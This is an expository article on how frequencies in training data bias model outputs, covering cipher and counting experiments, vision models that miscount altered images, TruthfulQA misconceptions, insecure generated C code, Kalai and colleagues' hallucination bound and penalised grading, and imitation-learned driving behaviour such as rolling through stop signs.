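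Similarly, GPT-4 computed (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, correctly 33% of the time, but it never computed (7/5)x + 31 correctly. It sorted words in alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and in reverse alphabetical order with 32%. When it sorted numbers, its accuracy was 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending order, which are mentioned about equally often in C4. This suggests that reversing an order isn't hard in itself.

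A rare task mainly affects the first factor in the formula, p(x|y). A model that has seen few examples of a cipher estimates this factor poorly, so the prior p(y) has more influence on the answer.

The probability of the input made less difference. When GPT-4 encoded English sentences into rot-13, its accuracy fell from 21% for likely sentences to 11% for unlikely ones. McCoy and colleagues found no significant effect of input probability on GPT-4 for reversal, Pig Latin or acronyms. They expected a rare input to matter mostly when the answer depends on having seen that exact input before, as with the birthday of a little-known person.

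In rot-13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because shifting a letter by 13 places twice returns the original. This allows a direct comparison between the effects of likely input and likely output. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when decoding into ordinary English and 21% of the time when encoding from it.

### Reasoning before answering

If the problem is unreliable computation, working in steps should help. McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a variant of the bat-and-ball puzzle, in which a pen and a pencil cost $2.50 together and the pen costs $2 less than the pencil. When asked for the answer before the reasoning, GPT-4 said the pen cost $1.25. Its explanation correctly found that the pencil costs $2.25, but then miscalculated 2.25 − 2 as 1.25, which matched the answer it had already given. When asked for the reasoning first, it reached the correct price of $0.25. This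 is only one puzzle, not an experiment, but it shows that the text a model has just written can also make a matching answer more likely, even when that answer is wrong.

In the cipher experiments, prompts that asked for intermediate steps raised decoding accuracy substantially. Likely sentences kept their advantage.

Reasoning models produce such steps without a special prompt. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train one of the first, o1, to solve problems through a chain of intermediate text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested the September 2024 preview of o1 on some of the earlier tasks. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely, though it did almost as well on the least likely sentences as GPT-4 had done on the most likely. On all four tasks where they varied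 the answer's probability, o1 also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

In the initial tests, o1 did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones. On acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, though it used far more tokens for the second letters. GPT-4 had scored 3% with second letters. When the researchers made the sorting task harder by choosing words that all began with "i", o1 again did much better at alphabetical order than at reverse order. With ciphers, a shift of 12 was as easy as a shift of 13 for likely sentences but harder for less likely ones.

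We would expect this if reasoning makes the computation more reliable without removing the prior. McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the prior could still influence the output. The model generates its intermediate steps with the usual bias towards likely text, and if it considers several lines of reasoning, it may favour one that leads to a plausible-looking answer.

The preview of o1 is now two years old, so its scores don't show how accurately current models decode ciphers. A model that decodes every sentence correctly can't show a gap in accuracy between likely and unlikely text. Token counts may also be worth measuring, because in the acronym task they showed a difference in difficulty that accuracy did not.

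### Images that contradict expectation

A photograph of a dog with five legs creates a similar conflict. The image determines the right answer, but nearly everything written about dogs implies four legs. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind for models that take images as well as text. They used an image generator to add a leg to 23 birds and 68 mammals, and checked the images by hand. Other tasks used altered car and shoe logos, flags with an extra or missing star or stripe, chessboards with a piece missing or replaced, and game boards with an extra or missing row or column.

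The five models in the main experiment answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On images of animals with an extra leg, their average accuracy was 2.12%, and 94% of the wrong answers gave the usual number of legs. Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5 and Grok-4.

| Model | Legs | Chess pieces | All seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 26.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0% | 9.0% | 16.6% |
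| GPT-4.1 | 9.5% | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| o3 | 0.9% | 42.7% | 18.5% |
| o4-mini | 0.2% | 44.1% | 20.3% |
| Grok-4 | 2.6% | 34.7% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.8% | 84.7% | 30.7% |

The overall averages somewhat overstate the models' ability, since one of the seven tasks consists of yes/no questions on which guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 did much better than earlier models on chess pieces, so the weakness isn't uniform and may have shrunk further in 2026 models. But GPT-5 was still wrong about legs more than 95% of the time, though people can count them almost perfectly after looking for two seconds.

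Of these tasks, the yes/no task is the most like a famous puzzle with a changed answer. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them, and the well-known answer to "Are they equal?" is yes. Vo and colleagues made versions in which the circles really do differ, and altered five other illusions in the same way. The models averaged 78% accuracy on the originals and 24% on the altered versions. A model that always gave the well-known answer would score 100% and 0%, and GPT-4.1 came close, with 92% and 5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, scoring higher on the altered versions (66%) than on the originals (43%).

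Two results suggest that recognising a familiar subject brings up the usual answer. Removing the background from the images raised average accuracy across all the tasks from 17% to 38% and cut the share of answers that matched the usual one from 76% to 35%. Writing the subject's name above the picture, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. But the expected answer doesn't have to come from training. For one task, Vo and colleagues invented grids in which every cell but one followed a regular pattern, and the models had to count the marks in that one cell. More than half of their wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern.

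On a subset of the questions, accuracy rose to about 40% as the number of reasoning tokens increased, then declined. The models often reasoned very little, and o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36% of the questions. A version of o4-mini that could crop and enlarge images with code did so on only 30% of them.

Repeated sampling didn't help much either. Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times on the whole test. On average, the most frequent answer to a question accounted for 93% of its runs, and at least one of the five answers was right for only 27% of the questions, so a majority vote would usually have returned a wrong answer. The two models' stated confidence averaged 91%.

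### Testing other explanations

The GPT models process text as word pieces (tokens) rather than individual letters, which could make any cipher difficult. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested both models on spelling 1,000 single-token words, and each got at least 99.8% right. They also matched each replacement word to the original in letters and in tokens, and the shuffled sentences reused the same words. Reversing a list of words doesn't involve letters, yet GPT-4 scored 44 points lower on unlikely sentences than on likely ones. Tokenisation may lower scores in general, but it can't explain the gap between likely and unlikely answers.

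Difficulty is also a poor explanation for the text tasks. Decoding an odd sentence takes the same letter shifts as decoding an ordinary one. In counting, larger numbers could be harder, so McCoy and colleagues compared numbers at least twice as common as their near neighbours with the numbers one or two above and below them. The average size was the same in both groups, but accuracy was still much higher for the common numbers.

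With images, it is harder to tell whether errors come from the model's expectations or from the difficulty of counting. The perfect scores on unaltered pictures don't show that the models can count legs, because a model could answer "four" for a normal dog without counting. The wrong answers are better evidence. Poor counting alone should produce scattered errors, such as three or six legs for a five-legged dog, but nearly all the wrong answers gave the usual number.

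Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision component in one small open model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. The classifier distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The complete model was right 50% of the time, which is chance, and it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The vision component's output therefore contained the information, but the complete model's answers didn't reflect it. However, the classifier had thousands of training images for exactly this distinction, and the complete model was also weak at telling four plain rectangles from five, at 66%. Poor counting probably contributes to the errors, along with a bias towards the usual answer.

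Another possible explanation, that the models misread the question, seems unlikely. In the cipher tests, the instructions were the same for likely and unlikely sentences and included a worked example, so a misreading should have hurt accuracy equally on both. Vo and colleagues used two neutral wordings for each counting question and added a yes/no version, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Across the tasks, the models answered the yes/no questions with 100% accuracy on the original images and 25% on the altered ones. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from what is visible raised counting accuracy by only 1.9 points.

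The most charitable explanation is that the model treats the odd word as the user's typing error. This is hard to dismiss for the sentence about the bridge, because somebody who writes "a bridge of their owl" most likely meant "own". McCoy and colleagues expect that people would often make the same correction. They present the test as evidence of how the models work, and accept that the habit is sometimes useful. The explanation also fits the same formula. If users make typing errors, then p(x|"own") is above zero, and a good reader should take the prior into account. But the prior has the same effect when the uncertainty comes from the model's own faulty computation.

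Counting separates the two cases, because a list of 29 letters contains no misspelling to correct, and people who ask for its length don't want a rounder number. For the images, Vo and colleagues made it explicit that an unusual count could be correct. They showed two models labelled pictures of a normal animal and a five-legged one, stated that the labels had been verified, and added a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, although a model could use that hint to improve its score by adding one to the usual number without looking at the picture. For o4-mini, the share of answers with the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy only reached 8%, so almost four in five of its answers were wrong in some other way.

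## Common falsehoods and rarely stated facts

A model can decode a cipher or count letters using only the input, but it has to learn a fact like a stranger's birthday from its training data. That learning can fail in two ways. The data may repeat a falsehood so often that the model learns it, or the data may be accurate but state the fact so rarely that the model never learns it and makes up a plausible answer.

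Rarely stated facts and common falsehoods tend to cause different patterns of error. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Repeating the question exposes such errors because the answers vary. But a model that has learned a popular myth will probably give the same wrong answer each time.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

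*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it has a high likelihood under the model's training distribution. The paper contrasts these with mistakes from plain incompetence, such as when GPT-3, OpenAI's base model from 2020, answered 14812 instead of 152,643 when asked for 1241 × 123. A model that fits its data better should make fewer mistakes like that but repeat a widespread superstition more reliably, so Lin and colleagues expected larger models to do worse on questions about misconceptions.

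TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. They counted an answer as true if it asserted nothing false, even if it was "No comment", so they also rated whether each answer was informative.

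| GPT-3 size (parameters) | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

A human participant gave 94% true answers, and 87% that were both true and informative.

Truthfulness fell with model size, as predicted, but the share of answers that were both true and informative did not. The smallest model often counted as truthful because its answers were empty. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it replied, "You smash a mirror." The largest model answered that you get seven years of bad luck. True but uninformative answers fell from 22.8% to 2.2%, which more than accounts for the overall decline. The larger models had replaced empty answers with specific false ones.

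The selection of questions also put the largest GPT-3 at a disadvantage. On the 380 questions that Lin and colleagues hadn't tried on it, the average truth score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.28 for the largest, compared with 0.33 to 0.21 on the full set. The largest model did slightly better than the second largest on those 380 questions. However, GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that wasn't used to select questions, showed a similar decline. And when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Both results support the explanation that the models were imitating misconceptions.

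Later training changed the trend. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences, and WebGPT, which could search the web, both did better than GPT-3, as did a model that Anthropic had trained to answer as if given a prompt encouraging honesty. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the InstructGPT and Anthropic models improved slowly with size at the largest sizes, but Anthropic's model without the extra training still got worse as its size increased. Gopher, a DeepMind model whose training text had been filtered more heavily for high-quality sources, also improved at the largest size. This suggests that the problem came from the data and the objective, and that size only made it more visible.

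In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice version without access to the questions. Lin and colleagues responded with a new version that pairs one true answer with one false answer of similar length and format. According to *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably came close to human performance on it. But *Judging by the cover* reports that six surface features, such as the number of negations and the amount of hedging, still help to separate true from false answers in the new version. These cues make a high multiple-choice score from a recent model weaker evidence that it has stopped repeating misconceptions. They don't affect the 2021 result for written answers, because people judged those answers.

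### Insecure code that usually works

In programming, a common practice can be wrong and still work nearly all the time. A C program requests memory by passing a number of bytes to the function malloc, often the number of items multiplied by the size of each. If the product is too large for the variable that holds it, it wraps around to a smaller number. With 32-bit numbers, a request for 1,073,741,825 items of 4 bytes each becomes a request for 4 bytes. The program then writes past the end of that block, which an attacker may be able to exploit. A short check before the multiplication prevents the overflow.

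*Broken by Default* (2026) states that C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks this check, and suggests that models have learned to treat omitting it as correct practice. Explicitly instructing the models to write secure code improved results by only 4 percentage points on average, and had no measurable effect on the memory-allocation tasks. When the models reviewed their own code, they caught 70 of 89 flaws, so ignorance of the flaws doesn't fully explain why they wrote them.

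Other recent measurements also find many flaws, although the rates depend on the tasks and the detection method. *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025) found that about 30% of the programs from five code models were insecure at the first attempt. *SoK* (2025) reports a baseline of 45%. It also compared prompts containing vulnerable code with prompts containing a repaired version, and found differences of only 1.0% to 5.5% across six models, none of them statistically significant. This fits the idea that models learn insecure patterns in training rather than copying them from the user's code. *GenSIaC* (2025) cites an early study of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which about 40% of 1,689 programs were vulnerable.

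Newer models aren't always safer. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found a higher vulnerability rate in GPT-4o than in the older GPT-3.5-turbo. That resembles the TruthfulQA trend, but the study covered only eight models, which differed in training data and instruction tuning as well as age.

None of these results traces a particular flaw to counts in the training data, so the link to common practice remains a plausible hypothesis. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) found passwords written directly into generated Java programs and outdated encryption methods, and tentatively attributes these flaws to similar code in the training data. It also suggests that models omit steps for setting up secure connections because complete examples are scarce, so rarity may contribute too.

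### Why accurate data still lead to errors

Kalai and colleagues use the yes/no "Is-It-Valid" problem to derive a minimum error rate for a base model whose training text contains no falsehoods.

Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes. The training text comes from a distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The trained model has distribution p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability p̂ gives to strings in E.

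An Is-It-Valid test consists of strings drawn half from p and half at random from E, with every error equally likely. Any language model can take this test. The tester looks up the model's probability for a string and labels the string valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. The threshold is the probability each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv, and the theorem states that

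err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats wrong labels above and below the threshold separately. Each error string makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. The model generates each error string above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so that string adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

A wrong label below the threshold means that the model gives a valid string very little probability, at most 1/|E|. There are at most |V| such strings, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. Training pushes the model to give all the strings below the threshold, taken together, as much probability as they have in real text. Any of that probability beyond |V|/|E| must go to errors.

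The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. If a question has only one right and one wrong answer, the term is 1 and this bound is useless, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple choice.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to strings above the threshold and those strings' share of real text. It measures one kind of miscalibration, which ordinary training should keep small because correcting it lowers the loss.

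### The birthday case

Suppose a training text mentions 1,000 people equally often, always in the form "X was born on" followed by a date. Ignoring leap years, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 possible errors. A model trained on this text has learned 800 of the birthdays and has no information about the other 200.

Each person accounts for 0.001 of the text. For an unknown person, the model spreads this evenly over 365 dates, giving each statement a probability of 1/365,000. That is just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the tester labels all 200 of the true statements about these people as errors. They make up 20% of the real text and therefore 10% of the test, which gives err_iiv = 0.10. The model is calibrated, so δ = 0, and the bound is

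err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 0.197

The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199, so the bound is almost exact here.

If the model instead said "I don't know" about the 200 people, it would make no errors. But if the training text never contains that sentence, the model would be giving 20% of its probability to text with a frequency of zero, so δ would be 0.20 and the bound would drop to about zero. In this example, a model can avoid errors only by departing from the frequencies it was trained to match.

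Nobody has a list of the facts a model is missing, so Kalai and colleagues estimate their share with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It uses the share of examples in a sample that occur exactly once as an estimate of the probability that the next example will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of further questions drawn in the same way should concern birthdays that the data don't contain. A base model should therefore err on at least about 20% of those questions. The errors don't have to involve the people mentioned once, because the model may have memorised their birthdays.

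The full theorem subtracts some corrections. One is 2/364, or about half a percentage point, because each person has 364 wrong dates. Another is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. This is 11.8 points for a million examples and 1.5 points for 100 million. For a calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is therefore about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

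The theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern. This is reasonable for birthdays but less so for native languages, for example, which are often easy to guess from where people live. The theorem also fits the observation that models seldom get country capitals wrong, since text mentions them often. Invented references fit it less well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, that a publication is usually mentioned in many places, yet fabricated references have been a prominent problem. So a model can also fail on facts that its data state several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store such details less reliably than a database would.

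### Grading that rewards a guess

Further training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer with factual errors.

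Accuracy scores don't show how often a model answers wrongly rather than declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% incorrectly, because it declined to answer most questions. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

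The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence above which a guess should pay off. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) If an answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

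c − 3(1 − c) = 4c − 3

The average score for an answer is positive only when c, its probability of being right, is above 0.75. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.2 points on average, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6. A random guess at someone's birthday loses almost 3.

Some school exams have long penalised wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty and to add it to the main benchmarks instead of creating separate hallucination tests. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how this would change the incentive to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answered each SimpleQA question twice, and the program replaced the answer with "I don't know" if the two were inconsistent. The table gives average scores without and with the safeguard.

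| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Stated penalty of 1 per error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would adopt the safeguard for all four models based on the penalised score, but reject it based on accuracy alone. Stating the penalty in the question also helped on its own, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 at a penalty of 1. But the models were still overconfident. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

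Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard raised scores when the stated penalty was zero. That comparison is less informative because they had the model pick the better of its two answers in that case instead of abstaining.

The safeguard, like a majority vote, misses a misconception that the model repeats in both answers. A penalty for wrong answers has a similar limit, because a model that is 95% confident in a myth will still answer when the confidence threshold t is 0.75.

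### Objections and what changed in 2026

Some researchers and journalists have argued that hallucinations are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that this is true only of base models. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. This example shows that a system can avoid false statements, but not that a system as broadly useful as a chatbot can.

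Kalai and colleagues argue that better search and larger models will not eliminate the grading problem, because some questions have no available answer, however capable the model is. When a search finds nothing reliable, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess.

Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue that regulators and researchers usually evaluate hallucinations by looking for checkable factual errors, and so miss fluent, persuasive text that distorts its subject without stating a clear falsehood. The Is-It-Valid theorem avoids part of this objection because it works for any division of strings into valid ones and errors, but the proposed grading scheme still needs someone to mark each answer as right, wrong or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues accept that these three categories are a simplification. They also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real questions, so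 a model that responds well to stated penalties might not judge unstated ones well.

Right-or-wrong scores clearly reward guessing, and developers use such scores to choose models. It is harder to establish that this makes models hallucinate more. The SimpleQA experiment changed the prompts and scoring of finished models, so it didn't test whether models trained under different grading schemes would hallucinate less.

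Some evaluations have begun to penalise wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. This is a step towards their proposal, but one developer's report doesn't show that the main leaderboards have changed their scoring.

Hallucination rates have reportedly fallen substantially since early models, but they still vary widely between models. Live in the Future, a website, lists 2026 results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each had an accuracy of about 57%, but their hallucination rates were 86%, 36% and 50% respectively. If these rates are shares of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions and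 Claude Opus 4.7 to about 15%. The rates can't be shares of all questions, because GPT-5.5's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to more than 100%.

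## What driving models learn from human drivers

Driving models can pick up bad habits from human drivers, much as text models pick up misconceptions from human writing. Many driving models learn by imitation, which means engineers train them to reproduce the recorded movements of human drivers. A movement then counts as correct if it matches what the driver did, whether or not that was legal.

### From traffic scenes to movements

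*DriveGPT* (Huang, Wolff and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from the self-driving company Cruise that closely resembles a language model. Its input is the map and the recent paths of the car and nearby road users. A transformer turns these into tokens and combines them into a summary of the scene. A second transformer uses the summary to predict the car's positions one step at a time, as a language model predicts tokens.

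At each step, the model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of actions. An action aₜ is a change in the car's movement from one step to the next:

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + (sₜ − sₜ₋₁) + aₜ

If the car moved 1.0 metre in the last step and the action is −0.2 metres, it moves 0.8 metres in the next step. An action of zero keeps the speed constant, so stopping takes several braking actions in a row.

The training loss is cross-entropy, and the target is the action on the list closest to what the human driver did. To plan, the program samples many paths, one action at a time, and reduces them to six representative ones.

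Huang and colleagues trained models of this kind on up to 120 million segments of human driving. Training on the full dataset instead of 2.2 million segments cut the rates at which planned paths left the road and hit stationary road users by about 80% each. More data helps a model handle situations it would otherwise have seen too rarely. But, as at the stop sign, it doesn't make a rare lawful action more probable if the mix of behaviour stays the same. The five measures in this planning test also wouldn't detect a rolling stop. Three of them compare the planned paths with the recorded one, so a model that stopped where the human rolled through would tend to score worse.

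*RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent "vision-language-action" design, which starts from camera images and contains an actual language model. It converts half a second of front-camera video, the car's recent motion and its route into tokens. A small language model with about 0.6 billion parameters combines them, and a separate decoder predicts 50 movements of a tenth of a second each. The training target is again the recorded human path.

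The companies with cars on the road have published less. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* compiles what they have made public. Waymo has described three connected networks. One uses cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, to locate objects quickly and precisely. A second, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes. The third combines their outputs and chooses the car's movements. Waymo trains all three together on real driving, using errors in the final prediction to adjust every part. Engineers call this end-to-end training.

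Tesla also says that it trains end to end. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI work, said that the company gave up its earlier modular design because human values had proved very difficult to write as code. These public accounts don't include either company's training loss, its mix of recordings or its rule for choosing one movement from several. Without those details, outsiders can't calculate how likely either car is to perform a particular rare manoeuvre.

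### The stop sign in Palo Alto

The best-known case of a lawful manoeuvre that drivers rarely perform comes from Tesla. In August 2023, Elon Musk streamed a drive through Palo Alto with Elluswamy in a Model S running FSD V12, which Musk said contained no code for stop signs. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that the car slowed at one stop sign without halting and drove over the painted marking. Elluswamy said Tesla's analysis of its data showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

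Tesla didn't publish the data behind the 0.5%, so nobody else can check it. The figure must also depend on how a stop is defined. A driver who slows to 1 km/h has not stopped if the criterion is zero speed, but might count as stopped under a looser one. The drivers in Tesla's data may also differ from drivers in general.

Musk's remark is consistent with what we would expect from the training objective. But Kothari doesn't explain how Tesla intervened, and it isn't clear whether the software in the demonstration already included the extra training. If it did, the training hadn't fully worked. Either way, a single roll at a junction is weak evidence of how the system usually behaves.

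In an earlier episode, sometimes confused with this one, Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs by design. *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), a letter from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator, acknowledges a recall of 53,822 cars over this "rolling stop" function. According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, the owner had to enable the function in the settings, and it worked only at junctions where every road had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The car also had to be travelling below 5.6 mph with good visibility, and its software had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries related to the function.

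In that case, programmers had specified when the car could break the law, so a software update could disable the function. A habit learned from recordings isn't a separate function that developers can turn off, so they have to change the recordings, how heavily training weights them, or the procedure that chooses the car's movements.

### How much more a full stop would have to count

One way to change the outcome is to give lawful recordings more weight in training. In the earlier example of 1,000 approaches to a stop sign, 5 drivers stopped and 995 rolled through. Suppose each full stop counts w times in the loss, and let q be the probability that the model gives to stopping. The loss is then

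L(q) = −[0.005·w·ln q + 0.995·ln(1 − q)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives the probability of a full stop for which this loss is lowest:

q = 0.005w / (0.005w + 0.995) = w / (w + 199)

| Weight on each full stop | Probability of a full stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 15 | 7.0% |
| 100 | 33.4% |
| 199 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 83.4% |
| 19,701 | 99% |

Each full stop must therefore count more than 199 times before stopping becomes the most probable action. At a weight of 200, a program that always takes the most probable action would stop every time, but one that samples its actions would still roll through almost half the time. To stop 99% of the time, the sampling program would need a weight of 19,701.

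Deleting recordings has the same effect. If the developers kept all five full stops but only four of the rolling stops, full stops would be the most common behaviour without any weighting.

The required weight depends heavily on Elluswamy's figure for the share of drivers who stop. If that share is s, the weight is (1 − s)/s, which is 199 when s is 0.5%, 19 when s is 5%, and 4 when s is 20%. A looser definition of a full stop could therefore make the required weight much smaller.

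Large weights also make the model depend heavily on a few recordings. At a weight of 199, the five full stops have as much influence as all 995 rolls. If one of those five drivers stopped well past the line, that mistake would account for a tenth of the total weight.

A more basic difficulty is deciding which recordings to weight more heavily. Suppose one of the 995 drivers had crossed the junction at full speed and the other 994 had rolled through. If the developers weighted each kind of behaviour in inverse proportion to its frequency, the model would give rolling, stopping and speeding through a probability of one third each. Weighting by rarity alone would raise the probability of the most dangerous behaviour along with that of the lawful one, because both are rare.

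### Rare braking and launching in recorded traffic

Sudhakar and colleagues measured how often important movements appear in real driving recordings. They counted a frame as hard braking if the car decelerated at more than 3 metres per second squared at any point in the next five seconds. About 1.5% of frames met this definition, and about 2.8% were launches from a standstill. Most of the remaining frames show smooth driving at nearly constant speed, so braking and launching have little influence on the average loss.

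Hard braking may be rare in the dataset as a whole but still be the usual response when a car approaches a red light too fast. A model that matched the frequencies for each scene would then brake correctly. But as with rare tokens, training may end before the model fits those scenes well. The stop sign case differs because the lawful action remains improbable there even after perfect training.

Their system, RedLight-VLA, uses two methods to give these scenes more influence. In the first, a program examines the path the human driver took over the next five seconds and gives the scene a larger weight if the path contains braking, slowing, a launch or strong acceleration. The researchers fixed the weights before training according to how rare each event was, and capped them at 15. They also rescaled them to average 1, which keeps the overall size of the loss the same.

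The second method teaches the model about traffic lights and stop lines directly. Three extra tokens pass through the language model, and small networks use them to predict whether a relevant light is present, whether it is red or green, and where the stop line is. The training labels come from the car's existing perception software, so no person has to label the images. On held-out frames, the predictions agreed with that software about 95% of the time on whether a light was present and about 94% on its colour.

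The table gives the main results at junctions. Overshoot means the predicted path crosses the stop line at a red light, but the human driver stayed behind it. A false stop means the predicted speed drops below 1 metre per second at a green light, but the human drove on.

| Training | Red-light overshoot | False stops at green | Speed error at the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 7.3% | 3.2% | 0.816 m/s |
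| With light and stop-line prediction | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.773 m/s |
| With both methods | 6.8% | 3.9% | 0.712 m/s |

Overshoot falls only slightly, and unnecessary stops increase. Sudhakar and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals. They also didn't run these three tests on the weights without the second method, so the table can't show how much the weights alone would reduce overshoot.

For path accuracy, the weights were tested separately. Near traffic lights and stop lines, the average distance between the predicted and recorded positions over three seconds was 0.274 metres with ordinary imitation, 0.264 with the weights and 0.247 with both methods. Away from junctions, using both methods reduced this error by about the same amount, from 0.268 to 0.241 metres, so much of the benefit was not specific to traffic rules. With 25% fewer training sequences, using both methods still beat ordinary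 imitation on path accuracy, overshoot and stop-line speed, though it still led to more false stops.

Weighting training examples by what the driver did next can make a model too cautious. Suppose that in some ambiguous scene, 10% of drivers brake and 90% continue. A weight of 15 on the braking examples raises their share from 10% to 1.5/(1.5 + 0.9), or 62.5%, which makes unnecessary braking the most common action in the weighted data. This could contribute to the false stops but can't fully explain them, because the version without weights had slightly more.

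These tests also use the human driver as the standard. If the recorded driver crossed the line at a red light, a prediction that did the same would not count as overshoot. The researchers compared predictions with recordings instead of letting the model drive, so the results can't show what would happen after the model made a mistake.

### Averaging, misleading cues and drift

Imitation can also fail when the correct behaviour isn't rare. One cause is a model that outputs a single path and learns by minimising its distance from the recorded ones. Imagine an obstacle in the middle of a wide road. Half the drivers pass 2 metres to the left and half pass 2 metres to the right. If ŷ is the model's predicted sideways position, the average squared error is

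0.5(ŷ + 2)² + 0.5(ŷ − 2)² = ŷ² + 4

If human drivers pass an obstacle equally often at positions −2 and 2, the average squared error is lowest at a predicted position of ŷ = 0, which sends the car into the obstacle. If the loss uses absolute distances instead, every position between −2 and 2 has the same average error, so the loss treats hitting the obstacle as no worse than passing it. Both valid manoeuvres are common here, and giving them equal extra weight would not change either result. A model like DriveGPT can avoid this failure because it gives each action its own probability and then samples one.

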